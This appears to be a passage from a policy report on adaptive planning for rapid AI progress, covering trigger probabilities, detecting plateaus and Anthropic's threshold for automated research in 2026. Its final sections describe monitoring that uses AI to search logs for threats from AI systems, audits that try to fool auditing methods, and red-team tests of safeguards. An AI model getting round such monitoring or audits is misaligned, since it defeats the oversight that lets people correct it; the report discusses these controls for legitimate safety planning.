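| New academic fields and specialist agencies | High | Low unless started years before | Slow results |
| Long-run labour policy | High | Low | Events may overtake it |

These ratings are judgments, and a preparation's row can depend on how it is designed. A licensing agency that takes eight years to set up is slow institution building, but it becomes a tool for takeoff if parliament grants its powers in advance and a few existing officials can use them within a week.

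### When should a plan change?

An adaptive plan specifies in advance what planners will measure, at what value they will act, and what they will do. London's flood defence plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works roughly this way. The Environment Agency tracks sea level and other indicators, and it can bring forward or postpone decisions such as replacing the Thames Barrier, so it does not have to know now how high the sea will be in 2100.

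Lempert, Popper and Bankes reached a similar conclusion about pollution and economic growth over the coming century. Fixed policies failed in many of their simulated futures. A policy that set near-term targets and relaxed them if the cost rose too high did reasonably well in far more of those futures.

Every trigger can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm makes a government act when no takeoff is coming, and a missed alarm leaves it idle when one is. If a false alarm costs F, a missed one costs M, and the chance of takeoff is p, acting is better when:

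p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a reporting rule would prevent a net 99 units of harm in a takeoff and do one unit of harm if there is no takeoff. The government should then introduce the rule if it thinks the chance of takeoff is above 1%. If a halt to large training runs would prevent a net 70 units of harm when needed and do 30 when unnecessary, the chance should be above 30% before the government orders one. A sensible plan therefore has several triggers, with the least harmful and most easily reversed measures at the lowest probability. Officials can follow it without agreeing on the exact probability, as long as they agree on whether it has passed the next trigger.

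A halt triggered by a false alarm could delay medical treatments, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Officials who have raised one false alarm will also find it harder to get people to listen to the next. A missed alarm could leave people without the knowledge or authority to correct AI systems, because people had stopped taking part in the research that produced those systems.

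Opponents of early action argue with good reason that early restrictions may fall on the wrong systems, because nobody knows exactly what a dangerous future model will look like. Governments also rarely give up emergency powers willingly. Expiry dates would keep a mistaken restriction from becoming permanent by default. For example, a power to halt training runs could lapse after 60 days unless the legislature renewed it.

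This argument is much weaker against preparation. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks, according to Chan and colleagues, so it could all happen during a parliament's summer recess. Passing a power to act, training the staff who would use it and rehearsing the decision all take longer than that. A government that waited for certainty before starting these preparations would finish them too late to use them.

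### How long would a plateau take to recognise?

A plateau calls for the opposite change, moving money from emergency measures to slower work. The danger is declaring a plateau too early, as several commentators did in August 2025.

Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a rough idea of the delay. The best score had been rising by about 15 points a year. Suppose each measurement is typically off by two points, because benchmarks are imperfect and companies release models at irregular intervals. A comparison of two measurements is then typically off by 2.8 points, so planners should want a difference of about 5.7 points before they trust it. The time they need is:

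years needed = 5.7 / difference in yearly growth

The index would fall 5.7 points behind its old trend after about four and a half months if progress stopped completely, or after nine months if the pace halved. A government could therefore learn within months that progress had slowed, but it would need almost two years to tell a complete plateau from a slowdown to three points a year.

The flat scores of autumn 2025 were weak evidence because the index had fallen only about 2.2 points behind its trend, close to the assumed error of two points. The real error may be larger. Even with a year of Anthropic's data, METR found that reasonable methods gave estimates ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

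After six months of flat scores, planners could start cheap projects suited to a plateau. They should keep their emergency powers and testing teams for much longer, because any stall might end.

Planners can sometimes detect a change in the pace of AI progress sooner by watching causes as well as results. A fall in orders for AI chips, for instance, would suggest slower progress before any benchmark did. A rising share of research done by AI, combined with faster gains in algorithms, would suggest faster progress. No single number is safe to rely on, partly because a company that faces restrictions above a certain test score has a reason to stay just below it.

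### What outsiders cannot see

The public record may also differ from what is happening inside companies. A company could keep its best models for internal research, as Anthropic did for some of 2026. If all the leading companies did this, public benchmark scores would level off just as they would in a plateau, perhaps while AI research was speeding up.

Brinsa points out that release dates can mislead outsiders too. A model may already have been helping staff build its successor before the public learns about it at release. The day most employees can first use the model is therefore a better date for a signpost, and METR used that date for models Anthropic had not released.

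METR's staff had limited information even before Anthropic redacted their report. They relied on interviews and company records. They did not ask Anthropic to let them try the unreleased models, and it did not give them access. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data.

The redactions had a serious purpose, since publishing a new training method would work against slowing AI down. But regulators could receive such information in confidence, as bank supervisors do. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might produce the evidence once, but a government needs the same figures every month to use them as a signpost.

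### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains the best available example of a signpost. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to automation.

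Dramatic acceleration has two conditions:

- **Pace:** Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be double the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- **Cause:** Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

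Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' progress in one. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency normally each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold. This is a far harder test than doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic says the two are different.

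Readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, so Anthropic (2026) defined it more clearly in April, soon after introducing it. The company said the substance had not changed significantly.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Anthropic's public position changed quickly during the autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the changes using the documents Anthropic filed before its planned share sale.

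| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that AI has accelerated its progress by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before |
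| 6 November | Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic states that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 concerned one model, while its filing the next day concerned the company's overall pace. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models instead of what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it includes the word "expect". But as Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

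Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met both conditions. The condition about the cause is fairly easy to meet, because automation only has to plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Tadepalli suspects that extra computing for experiments helped, but that would not be enough to rule out such an explanation.

The pace is more debatable because it depends on the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without much help from AI. According to Zinner, Anthropic reported in August that it was fairly confident factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. If that speed-up lasted for three generations of models and raised the pace to 1.2 times METR's baseline, doubling that pace would mean reaching 2.4 times the baseline,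 which is above METR's central estimate but well within its range.

Researchers also disagree about whether the July models had already crossed the threshold. METR thought they might have, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

On observed evidence alone, the crossing is likely but not certain. Under Anthropic's rules, its expectation settles the matter. Acting on an expectation is sensible here because a benchmark trend can show faster progress only after researchers have trained the models, and by then the faster research has already happened. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a private forecast as easily as a measurement.

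### What does crossing it require?

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause or slow down. The company plans several kinds of safety work instead:

- ambitious security research aimed at the world's best-equipped attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats from employees or from AI systems
- systematic checks of how its models behave, including attempts to fool its own auditing methods
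- internal tests that find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes
- public reports on this work, with review by at least one independent expert party

Some of the work began before the threshold, as a good adaptive plan requires. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its goal for internal testing on 6 October, almost three months early. The company compared an automated system with bug bounties run between April and September, but only for safeguards against biological weapons.

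Anthropic also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry at this threshold. Developers should be able to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse their models to cause a catastrophe. They should also be able to argue that no employee, including the chief executive, could do so, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone, because if a careful company stopped development, careless ones might continue without it.

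A company acting alone does face that problem. But as a result, a signpost meant to warn of an intelligence explosion mainly leads to more monitoring and reporting. These are the right measures for a low trigger, since they do little harm if the alarm is false. Anthropic lacks a higher trigger with a firm commitment to slow down. It says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer, and it has made some commitments that depend on its competitors' behaviour, but the public can't tell from either at what level of acceleration it would stop.

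The review rules may be the most valuable consequence for outsiders. When a risk report covers models beyond the threshold and has significant redactions, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version, leaving out only what the law or its legal rights require. It asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may criticise the company and its redactions but may not reveal confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size.

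However, reports come out only every three to six months, with extra ones for some new models. If progress doubles in speed, six months will bring as much of it as a year did before. A reviewer with permanent access could instead publish a short statement every month on whether Anthropic met each condition of the threshold, and how confident the reviewer was. It would reveal no training methods, and a government could base its own triggers on it.
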